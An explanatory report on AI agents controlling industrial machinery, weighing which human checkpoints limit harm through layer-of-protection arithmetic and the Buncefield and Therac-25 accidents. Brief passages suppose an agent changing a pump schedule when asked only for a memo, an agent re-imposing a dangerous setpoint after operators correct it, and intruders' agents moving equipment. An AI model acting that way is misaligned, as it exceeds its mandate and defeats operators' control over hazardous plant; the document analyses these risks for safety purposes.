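# AI agents in direct control of physical machinery: which human checkpoints limit catastrophic harm

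## From a computer's decision to a moving machine

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. It opens and closes the valves of a waterworks, switches the breakers of a power grid and keeps a chemical reactor within its temperature limits. Unlike office computing, OT acts directly on the physical world, so its mistakes can't always be corrected like an error in a spreadsheet. After a tank overflows, for example, staff can only clean up the spill.

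When a computer's output leads to physical action, people have usually approved the action, carried it out, watched it or repaired the damage. AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software tools, can now take over some of these roles. How much danger this adds depends on how much the people in those roles contributed to safety, which is hard to determine.

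### One command, from the office to the pump

Suppose a water company wants to run one of its pumps a little slower at night to save electricity. A planner on the office network compares power prices with the town's demand and writes a request. In the control room, an operator reads the request, checks the level in the town's storage tank and types a new speed on a screen called a human-machine interface. This speed is the setpoint, the target value that a controller is designed to maintain.

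The controller, often called a programmable logic controller (PLC), is an industrial computer that reads sensors and commands actuators. Actuators, such as valves, breakers, brakes and the pump's motor, turn signals into physical effects. The controller compares the new setpoint with the speed measured by a sensor on the shaft and lowers the signal to the motor until the two match. If the pump's speed later drifts, the controller corrects it, even with nobody present.

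NIST, the US standards institute, calls this cycle a control loop in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. Each cycle can take from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop can supply the setpoint for another. For example, an operator may enter only a tank level, and a supervisory controller then calculates the pump speed. In small installations, a PLC may run the whole process with hardly any human involvement.

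Automation removed people from the innermost control loop long before AI agents came along, because people are too slow and too irregular for it. NIST makes this point in a list of design considerations that also calls human oversight and control essential in most safety-critical operations. That oversight happens outside the innermost loop, where people choose the setpoints and watch the results at a slower pace than the machinery runs. An AI agent that adjusts the pump would probably take over the operator's or planner's role and leave the controller in place. The controller would then carry out any setpoint it received, within the limits its engineers had programmed.

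Readings that show the result return along the same path. In one arrangement that NIST describes, the control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. The operator's screen therefore shows the pump's state at the last collection, and only as reported through the sensor, controller and network. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents that an OT system may face.

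Hazardous plants often have equipment alongside this path to prevent or stop dangerous operations. An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible unless a stated condition holds. For example, it might keep a pump from starting while its inlet valve is shut. A safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and actuators solely to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers traditionally kept these systems entirely separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in one would leave the other working. Some newer designs let the two communicate, and a few combine them in one device.

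### Where AI sits on the path today

Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to sort industrial networks into levels, numbered from the machinery upward. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), used the model to show where AI fits. The table below sets the examples in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) beside the stages of the pump command.

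| Level | What is there | In the pump example | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Office and corporate networks | The planner's request | Improving business workflows, including with AI agents and language models; analysing office and OT data together |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, with its archive of readings | The record of the pump's past flow and power use | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
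| 2 | Supervision of one process, with the operators' screens | The operator types the new speed | Spotting early signs of faults and alerting operators |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller adjusts the signal to the motor | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping a known safe state |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The motor slows; the sensor measures it | Supplying data for training models or noticing deviations |

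The divide runs between levels 3 and 4. According to CISA and its partners, predictive models are typically used below it. These models learn from past readings to estimate, for example, when a bearing will fail. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots and most current AI agents, are typically used above it and may work on data that the company has exported from the OT network. In this arrangement, an agent might draft the planner's request, but an operator would still type the number.

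The table lists examples, some established and some only potential, so it cannot show how many plants match it. It is also a year old. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is extending security monitoring to its operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells such monitoring, and so has an interest in that conclusion, though new products also suggest it. A September 2026 press release in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, announced a set of four AI agents for chemical and energy plants. They look for trouble across thousands of instruments before the conventional alarms go off, then help staff, who still do the work of resolving it. This brings agents into the daily running of a plant, much closer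 to the machinery than office work is. CISA and its partners expect equipment makers to sell more devices with built-in AI for modifying control.

### What people do along the path

A human checkpoint is a point at which a person can prevent, stop or reverse a physical effect. The pump command passes through several checkpoints, where people do quite different jobs.

An operator gives approval by reading the planner's request and agreeing to it. Approval can cover a single command or a piece of software that will then issue thousands of commands without further approval. Either way, the operator depends on the information in the request. CISA and its partners warn that language models sometimes fabricate plausible but false data, and an operator who has only the agent's account of the tank level cannot catch that kind of error by reading more carefully. Approval becomes a useful check when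 the operator can compare that account with the tank's gauge. Official advice nonetheless relies heavily on human approval. In its summary of the joint guidance, NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency, asks for a human in the loop on critical decisions.

Having a person carry out the command by hand is a stronger checkpoint, because nothing happens until that person acts. An agent that can only output text can recommend slowing a pump, but a person has to type the number or turn the valve. This also limits how quickly mistakes can accumulate, since one operator can mis-set only one pump at a time and may well notice something odd by the third. The protection weakens as the work becomes routine, because a person who copies every recommendation without looking at it adds little except delay.

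In a modern plant, the system far more often acts by itself while an operator watches and steps in if something looks wrong. This saves labour and lets the operator overrule the system, provided they notice the problem in time. A slow process, such as filling a reservoir, may give them hours. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They add that false alarms from AI distract and tire operators, so a system meant to help them monitor the plant can make them worse at it.

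Some checkpoints are physical objects on site. Many controllers have a key switch whose position determines whether anyone can change the controller's program. NIST advises owners to leave the key in the "Run" position, including on safety systems, except while an engineer is reprogramming the device. Someone then has to turn the key at the cabinet before the program can be changed, and this can't be done over a network. The switch protects the program but doesn't check whether a setting such as pump speed is sensible.

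The last job begins after the harm, when crews isolate the fault, replace what broke and restore service. Meanwhile, colleagues often keep the plant going by manual operation, which means running equipment by hand, on site, without remote or automatic control. NIST recommends designing plants so that they can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to no automation. But in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. According to The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, the figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The answers are self-assessments, and many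 of the other 85% could presumably sustain manual operations in part. AI may lower the number further, since CISA and its partners expect staff who rely on it heavily to lose the manual skills that they would need when it fails.

### Three routes to an actuator

An AI agent can reach the pump because the water company gives it access. The company decides that the agent will set the speeds and chooses which of the human jobs to keep. The most important approval happens once, at the start, when somebody signs off the whole arrangement. That approval authorises every later command, including bad ones.

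An agent can also act outside its task. Suppose the company asks it for a memo on possible savings on the electricity bill. If the agent has access to the scheduling software, it may change the pump's schedule instead of proposing the change. Because the company never decided that the agent should control the pump, it may not have considered who would watch the pump while the agent controlled it.

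An intruder may also use an AI agent to control the machinery. The owner's instructions and approval steps govern only the owner's agent, so stopping an intruder's agent depends on the protections around and inside the plant. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) warns that AI can make cyber attacks faster and enable less skilled people to carry them out. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI agents moved physical equipment within minutes in an isolated laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen.

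The pump responds in the same way whichever route the command took, but the route affects whether people along it can stop the command. A checkpoint that an owner designed for a cooperative agent may do nothing against an intruder, while a locked cabinet on site is the same barrier to both.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" here means causing mass casualties, or the loss of essential services over a wide area for weeks. A burst main or a ruined turbine falls well short of that, though it can be serious for the people involved.

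Official definitions of a catastrophe differ in detail but share similar features. The UK government scores sudden emergencies from 1 to 5 and reserves 5, "catastrophic", for those with the largest impacts, such as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* described the top score in an earlier edition of the government's risk register as more than 1,000 deaths and damage in the tens of billions of pounds. In the United States, the National Governors Association (2024) found no single agreed definition of a prolonged, widespread power failure, but listed a duration of several weeks and a wide geographical scale among its features. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, uses a stricter definition: an outage that covers multiple states or regions,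 affects tens of millions of people, lasts from several weeks to months and requires more help than utilities can lend one another.

NIAC also attributes the length of the outage to physical damage to the infrastructure. If every transformer still works, operators can restore power by closing the breakers, but if equipment has been destroyed, the outage lasts until replacements arrive. Repair crews therefore matter as much in limiting a catastrophe as the operator who might have prevented the damage. Manual operation matters for the same reason, but 48 hours of it covers only a small part of an outage that lasts several weeks.

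The UK register also rates some serious incidents well below catastrophic. In the 2026 edition, the government rates a national power outage as catastrophic, partly because water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would quickly fail too. It has raised the failure of water infrastructure to the same score. In the earlier edition that ITPro described, cyber attacks on infrastructure scored only 3, or "moderate", the same as severe storms and terrorist attacks on transport. Such an attack becomes a catastrophe only if the harm spreads or outlasts the means of coping with it.

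The incidents in the following sections range from the radiotherapy overdoses of the 1980s to an intrusion in Monterrey in 2026, and none reached the catastrophic level. They still provide evidence about things that would matter in a catastrophe, which are whether a person noticed, whether anything could still stop the machine, and how long the repair took. We can't determine from them how often detection, stopping and repair would all fail together across a whole country.

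To judge whether a checkpoint limits harm, one has to know whether the person had independent information, enough time and the power to stop the effect, and whether the fault that made the checkpoint necessary had also disabled it. A diagram of the plant does not show this. For the pumping station, it would show an operator between the office network and the controller, and a key switch on the cabinet. It would look the same if the operator's screen showed only what the agent had reported, or if the key had been in the wrong position since the last maintenance visit.

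## How safety engineers count a human operator as protection

The oil, gas and chemical industries estimate how much protection an operator provides using a method called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. Several companies developed it in the 1990s, and the standard textbook followed in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say engineers have probably carried out several million of these analyses since. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method, and much of the paper is about how companies misuse it.

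An analyst takes one accident at a time, such as a reactor that bursts after its cooling fails. They estimate how often the original upset happens and list the protection layers. A protection layer is any safeguard, human or technical, that can by itself stop an event from becoming an accident. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when it is needed. The rest is multiplication:

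accident frequency = upset frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

The company compares the result with the frequency it will tolerate. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives a scale for British fuel depots in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. On that scale, the risk of an explosion that could kill 11 to 50 people is broadly acceptable only at a frequency below 1 in 10 million a year.

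If the frequency is too high, engineers often add an automatic function to the plant's safety instrumented system. The international standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. Its main part, according to the February 2026 catalogue of IEC (2026), the International Electrotechnical Commission, is still the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL):

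| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A safeguard must meet several criteria to count as an independent layer. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to the standard, under which a layer must cut the risk at least tenfold and be available at least 90% of the time. It must also address the specific hazard, work independently of the other layers, be dependable and allow regular testing. The Process Safety Leadership Group adds that a complete layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and then do it in time. A high-level alarm on a tank is therefore only part of a layer, which also needs someone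 to hear the alarm and a working valve to close.

### Why an operator usually counts for a factor of ten

Analysts normally give an operator's response to an alarm a failure probability of 0.1, so they assume it makes the accident ten times rarer.

This figure is modest partly because most alarms reach the operator through the plant's ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, engineers can claim no more than a tenfold risk reduction for anything that depends on that system. Plants can make small changes to its hardware and software without the strict controls that apply to a safety system, so its past reliability is a weaker guide to its future performance.

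The other reason is that a person has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. A company that wants to claim a probability of failure below 0.1 must treat the whole chain, from sensor to valve, as a safety function under the standard, and a specialist must estimate the chance of human error at each step. Even then, the Process Safety Leadership Group supports industry advice that no function with an operator in it should count as SIL 2 or higher, which caps the credit for even a well-trained operator at a hundredfold reduction in risk.

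The credit can also fall well below a factor of ten. The typical values that Frederickson reproduces include a failure probability of 0.01 for a trained person who is not under stress, and between 0.5 and 1.0 for a person under stress. An operator who reduces the risk a hundredfold when calm may therefore reduce it by half at most, or not at all, in an emergency, when the protection is needed.

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, would accept the 0.1 figure on expert judgement alone only in fairly easy cases, where the operator has at least 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act, has explicit instructions, can respond without a team, and can see whether the response has worked. If any of these conditions is not met, the company has to support the figure with a calculation or with data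 from its own site.

Drills could provide such data, but according to Bridges and colleagues, most companies they deal with test their instruments but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. The 0.1 probability of operator failure in many safety files is therefore an assumption, made without timing the operators' responses.

### Four tests for a human checkpoint

The conditions for crediting an operator reduce to four tests, which apply equally well to somebody supervising an AI agent.

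The operator needs information independent of the failure that started the upset. If a faulty tank gauge started it, an analyst can't count an alarm that reads the same gauge, or an AI agent's own report on the tank.

The operator must also have enough time to act before the point at which nothing can prevent the accident. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator's allotted time to be at most half the time the process takes to reach that point. They also require more than 5 minutes if the operator can troubleshoot entirely from the control room, and more than 10 minutes if somebody has to go out into the plant.

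An operator who knows about a problem must also be able to stop its effect. If a pump has failed to stop on command, the operator needs another way to cut the flow and must be able to reach it safely.

Finally, the checkpoint must not share any cause of failure with the other layers. Analysts generally don't credit an operator with correcting their own mistake, because whatever caused it, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be present. Adding a coworker on the same shift doesn't solve this. Bridges and colleagues would count a work group only once in any scenario, however many people are in it.

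In a simple layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an operator who fails any one of the tests gets no credit as a protection layer. For example, an operator with perfect information but no working valve gets no partial credit for the information.

### How operators run out of time

An owner can often give the operator more time by setting the alarm earlier. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic shutdown needs two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises 8 centimetres, so the shutdown must act at 19.92 metres. The operator gets five minutes, during which the level rises another 20 centimetres, so the alarm sounds at 19.72 metres. Giving the operator 15 minutes would put the alarm at 19.32 metres. The owner would lose some storage space, which is presumably why alarm settings tend to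 rise over time.

The time available to respond also depends on what else the operator has to deal with. The UK's Health and Safety Executive advises in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alarm that leaves enough time when it sounds alone can leave far too little when hundreds of others sound too.

This happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. Lightning upset the process, and for several hours operators received more than one alarm every two or three seconds. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators had to handle 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. Meanwhile, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel.

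The refinery's operators had hours to stop the accident, so a LOPA based only on the speed of the process would have given them full credit. But HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, and screens that gave no proper overview of the process.

AI that sorts alarms by importance could plausibly help in such a flood. But the operator would then depend on the sorting, and would need another way to notice an alarm that the system had wrongly put at the bottom.

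### A worked example

Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Four layers of protection are meant to prevent an explosion. The control system should cut the heating (failure probability 0.1). If it doesn't, an operator should respond to an alarm (0.1). A separate safety system should then shut the reactor down (0.01), and a relief valve should open if the pressure still rises (0.01). These figures are invented but typical of the method.

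| Layers that remain | Calculation | Explosions per year | Compared with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | Same |
| All except the operator | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 10 times worse |
| Safety system and relief valve | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times worse |
| Relief valve only | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 times worse |

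Removing the operator makes an explosion ten times more likely. If the other layers are sound, the plant is still fairly safe, and an owner might reasonably decide that an AI agent can take over the job.

More protection is lost if the same cause also defeats the control layer. Suppose an AI agent both chooses the reactor's temperature and answers the alarms. If the agent chooses a dangerous setpoint, the controller will hold it, and the same mistaken view of the process may lead the agent to dismiss the resulting alarm. With both layers lost, an explosion is a hundred times more likely than with all four working. An analyst who only replaced "operator" with "agent" in the table and kept the 0.1 would miss this.

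The absolute numbers are much less reliable than the ratios. Bridges and colleagues think a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year is "meaningless", because people operate and maintain all the layers, and their errors can affect several of them. By that standard, the first three rows of the table are too optimistic to take literally.

They support this with the record of nuclear power, counting at least five meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years. That rate is more than 500 times higher than the risk in licensing calculations, which is 1 in a million per reactor per year. The comparison is crude, because it sets a licensing figure against reactors of many designs in many countries. If the five are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, a single tsunami caused three of them. That would make the estimate of the average rate less reliable, but it would also illustrate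 how one cause can defeat many safeguards together.

### When layers share a cause

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one cause that defeats several protection layers together. Their simplest way to include it in the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a layer's failures that come from causes it has in common with the other layer. For two layers that each fail with probability p:

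probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance that both layers fail from a shared cause, and the second is the chance that they fail independently at the same time. Suppose two layers each fail 1 time in 100, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009², or about 0.00008, so both layers fail about 0.0011 of the time. If they were fully independent, the figure would be 0.0001, so this modest share of common causes makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

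Adding a third layer of the same kind barely helps if the shared cause defeats it too. The probability that every layer fails drops only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010, although three independent layers would fail together one time in a million. Reducing the overlap helps more, for example by giving one layer a different sensor or a different maintenance crew. The formula works best for pairs of similar devices. Nobody has a good general value of beta for a person and a machine, so an analyst who picks one is largely guessing.

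Sometimes two apparent layers of protection overlap completely. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol spill from equipment that captures fumes at fuel depots. The equipment's overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system and failed when that system failed, so the two should be counted as one layer.

Protections that rely on people can overlap in less obvious ways. A company may ask one worker to check a valve that another has closed, but the Process Safety Leadership Group warns that the checker often relies on the first worker to point out the valve. If the first worker points to the wrong one, the checker may confirm that it is closed without noticing the mistake. The first worker may also take less care, knowing that somebody will check. An AI agent reviewing another agent's command could similarly miss an error if both use the same faulty data.

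Human error affects the hardware layers too. A relief valve often has manual valves on either side so crews can isolate it for maintenance. In company data that Bridges and colleagues cite, workers had left one of these shut in about 1% to 4% of cases, even with a tag saying it was sealed open. The textbook committee therefore advised a failure probability of 0.1 for such a relief valve until the site could prove a better figure. In the worked example, that change would make an explosion ten times more likely, the same effect as removing the operator. Automating the control room therefore doesn't remove people from the risk calculation, because they still maintain the last layer of protection.

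### Buncefield

The Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, appeared to have several layers of protection against overfilling a tank. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912. At 03:05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck while the level kept rising, and by 05:37 petrol was pouring from the roof. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across and exploded shortly after 06:00. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by the UK's safety and environment regulators, gives this chronology. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

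The supervisors in the control room could watch the level on a screen, which also showed a red emergency stop button. There were three alarms at increasing heights. A separate high-level switch should have closed the valves automatically if everything else failed. An analyst might have assigned a failure probability of 0.1 to the supervisors and 0.01 to the switch, and concluded that only one stuck gauge in a thousand would lead to an overflow.

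The supervisors had no information independent of the stuck gauge. All three alarms used its reading, so none could sound. The supervisors habitually relied on alarms to know when to stop filling, and the display for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four other windows.

Two and a half hours passed between the gauge sticking and the overflow, ten times the 15 minutes that Bridges and colleagues look for. That time did not help, because nobody knew they needed to act. The supervisors also could not predict how much time they had, because the flow in the pipeline rose without their knowledge from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. An alarm that gave them ten minutes to respond at the old rate would have given them about six at the new one.

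They would have struggled to stop the flow even if they had noticed. Nobody had ever connected the red button, though several supervisors believed it worked. Unless the high-level switch stopped that pipeline automatically, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

The switch had its own sensor and would have looked independent on any diagram. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor who installed the switch did not fit the padlock, apparently thinking it was there to prevent tampering. The site tested the switch periodically, but a test could leave the switch disabled because the unsecured lever could stay in or fall into the wrong position afterwards.

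The same contractor maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in a little over three months. The Competent Authority found that staff did not log these faults consistently and that the operations manager didn't know how often they occurred. Both devices depended on the same contractor and on a management that did not notice when safety equipment stopped working, even though the devices shared no faulty part.

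The supervisors had dealt with the gauge's failures before, sometimes by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. If they caught a dozen or so failures and missed one, their record was close to the one-in-ten assumption, although we don't know how many of those failures happened while the tank was filling. The 0.1 may have been a fair estimate of how often the supervisors would miss a failure, but it was a poor estimate of the overall protection because no other safeguard worked on the night they missed one.

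Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers eventually saw the cloud of petrol vapour and alerted staff, and at 06:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started a firewater pump, which probably produced the spark that ignited the vapour.

Analysts who applied LOPA's rules properly would have caught much of this, because the rules exclude an alarm that depends on the failed gauge and require evidence that a switch works. But analysts do not always apply them properly. After the fire, depot owners submitted LOPA studies of their own tanks. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* found that the studies in its sample had not identified all the possible causes of an overflow. The method also depends on judging correctly how bad the accident could be. Bridges and colleagues think few analysts before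 2005 would have expected more than a pool of burning petrol, and that analysts then would have regarded today's protections as excessive.

### When the cause is not random

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 assumes that a distracted operator and a broken safety system coincide only by chance. That assumption fails if somebody has arranged for both to happen together. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), a proposal for combining safety and security analysis, holds that when a cyber attack is among the possible causes, the control and safety systems can't be assumed to be independent.

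Even a rare cause of this kind can account for most of the estimated risk. If 1 in every 100 upsets in the worked example came from something that also disabled the control system, the operator's response and the safety system, only the relief valve would remain in those cases. They alone would produce an explosion once in 100,000 years, a hundred times as often as originally estimated for all causes.

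An AI agent's persistence is a problem even without an attacker. An operator who misses one alarm in ten provides useful protection against an upset that happens once a decade. But if an agent keeps restoring a dangerous setpoint after the operator corrects it, the operator has more chances to miss the alarm. If those chances are independent, the operator has a 65% chance of missing at least one alarm in ten attempts. They may do better once they realise what is happening, or worse if they come to regard the alarm as a nuisance.

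A draft third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, deals with malicious action only in its requirements for analysing hazards and risks. For other security requirements, IEC refers readers to separate standards. This division is sensible as long as someone uses the security team's findings to revise the figures in the safety file.

Security-minded hazard analysis starts with the same list of accidents but replaces the probabilities with yes-or-no judgements. For each accident, analysts consider whether someone in control of the network could trigger it, and which protection layers that person could also disable. They cross out those layers, whatever their safety integrity level (SIL). If the remaining layers could not prevent a catastrophe, the plant needs one that no one can disable through the network, such as a mechanical relief valve or a hard-wired trip.

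In the worked example, the control system comes off the list of protections first. The operator comes off too if they can see the reactor only through the control system's screens and act only through its commands. The safety system stays only if it is truly separate from the control system, and intruders did reach a safety system at an industrial plant in 2017. The relief valve stays. The owner could put the operator back on the list by installing a gauge on the reactor itself and a hand valve beside the steam pipe, as long as someone is on site to use them. More training would not put the operator back, because they were not removed for lack of skill.

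A weakness of this approach is that it treats a layer that would be very hard to disable the same as one with no protection at all. An owner can't use it to decide which of twenty possible improvements to pay for first. LOPA is better for that, and random faults are still common enough that it is needed.

An AI agent's mistakes don't fit neatly into either method. They need not be malicious, but they aren't random like the failure of a worn bearing, since an agent that misreads a situation once may well misread it again, including at every other site that uses the same model. To assign a human supervisor the usual 0.1 probability of failing to catch such mistakes, an analyst would have to show that the supervisor can detect them and stop the machine by means the agent does not control.

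## Therac-25: a radiotherapy machine that lost its hardware interlocks

The operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, sat outside a shielded room and learned about the radiation beam almost entirely from the software that controlled it. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the effects. Its maker, the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had installed only eleven.

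Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson adds in a later retelling, *Medical Devices*, that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and managed the software is only partial.

| Clinic | Dose intended (rads) | Dose received (rads, estimated) | Outcome |
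|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | Not given | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Not given | 13,000 to 17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Not given | Much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 180 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Died five months later |
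| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | Not given | Up to 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 86 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation. A single treatment is typically about 200 rads, and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. The overdoses hit small areas, which is more survivable than whole-body exposure, but the first Tyler patient still received roughly 90 to 140 times his prescribed dose in less than a second. The overdose figures are reconstructions, and when clinics simulated the faults, the totals varied enormously between machines.

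### What the earlier machine still had

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired electrons at a target and passed the resulting X-rays through a filter that evened out the beam and absorbed most of it. The electron beam therefore had to be about 100 times as strong as in electron treatment. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. A third position held only a mirror, used to line up the patient while the beam was off. The main danger was that the machine would fire a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

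AECL and a French company had built the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 by adding a computer to machines that already worked without one. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and had independent circuits that monitored how the electron beam was spread. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. The Therac-25's software positioned the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam.

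AECL left programming errors out of its March 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number. In effect, the company had removed a layer of protection and then assumed that the software replacing it would hardly ever fail.

In Tyler, the operator had corrected the treatment type from X-ray to electron within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Only part of the software acted on the correction, so the turntable and the beam were set for different treatments. Operators who had become quick at typing were more likely to trigger the fault. The 1987 overdose in Yakima had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass through a set-up routine, and at zero the software skipped its check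 of the turntable. The operator happened to give the set-up command at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror in its path.

AECL had reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, so the Tyler fault was in both machines. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped on the Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler deaths, the school's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the problem to the same fault. When students edited treatments in unusual ways, the software set up the machine wrongly, and the protective circuits kept the beam off.

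The two machines differed in other ways, but this is unusually direct evidence that an independent interlock can turn a lethal error into a nuisance. It covers only one of the faults, since nobody knows which errors caused the first three overdoses. The circuits also worked so well that the fault went unnoticed for years. The Therac-20's clean record was partly due to its hardware, so AECL could not reproduce it by copying the software. Leveson argued in *The Therac-25* (2017) that software is safe or unsafe only in the context of a particular system.

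### How AECL responded

After the first overdose, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL's engineers called back three days later and said this was impossible. The company did not investigate then, or when the patient sued that November.

AECL sent an engineer to Hamilton but could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position. It redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of at least 100,000. AECL admitted in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause.

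Hospitals believed AECL's number. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the physicist there ruled out an overdose partly because of it. Staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, but they didn't. AECL wrote that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

The Canadian radiation regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic had both recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, but AECL did not install one. The regulator also wanted the machine to end the treatment after a dose-rate malfunction, so that operators could not continue it, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

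After the first Tyler overdose, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, reportedly said it could not overdose a patient, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found no such problem, and the hospital resumed treatment on 7 April 1986. The second Tyler patient received his fatal dose four days later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, then took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error.

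AECL's first remedy was a letter telling clinics to remove the cap of the key used for corrections and disable its switch with tape. The FDA objected that the letter did not mention the hazard, and declared the machine defective. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating permanent changes when the last overdose happened in January 1987. The next month, US and Canadian authorities had AECL advise clinics to stop routine use of the machine.

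The final plan, in July 1987, included an independent turntable sensor and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An outside consultant inspected the software for a wider safety analysis but could not establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam spreading and energy, so AECL added interlocks independent of the computer for both. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain all the dangerous software problems had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results. That position is reasonable because an independent interlock can stop a dangerous beam even if nobody has found the error that produced it.

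### The operator at the console

In Tyler in March 1986, an experienced operator started the beam, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later said this could mean the dose was too high or too low. The screen showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. It also labelled the stop a "pause", which indicated a minor problem and let her continue by pressing one key.

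She pressed it. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. Her video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so she didn't know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door.

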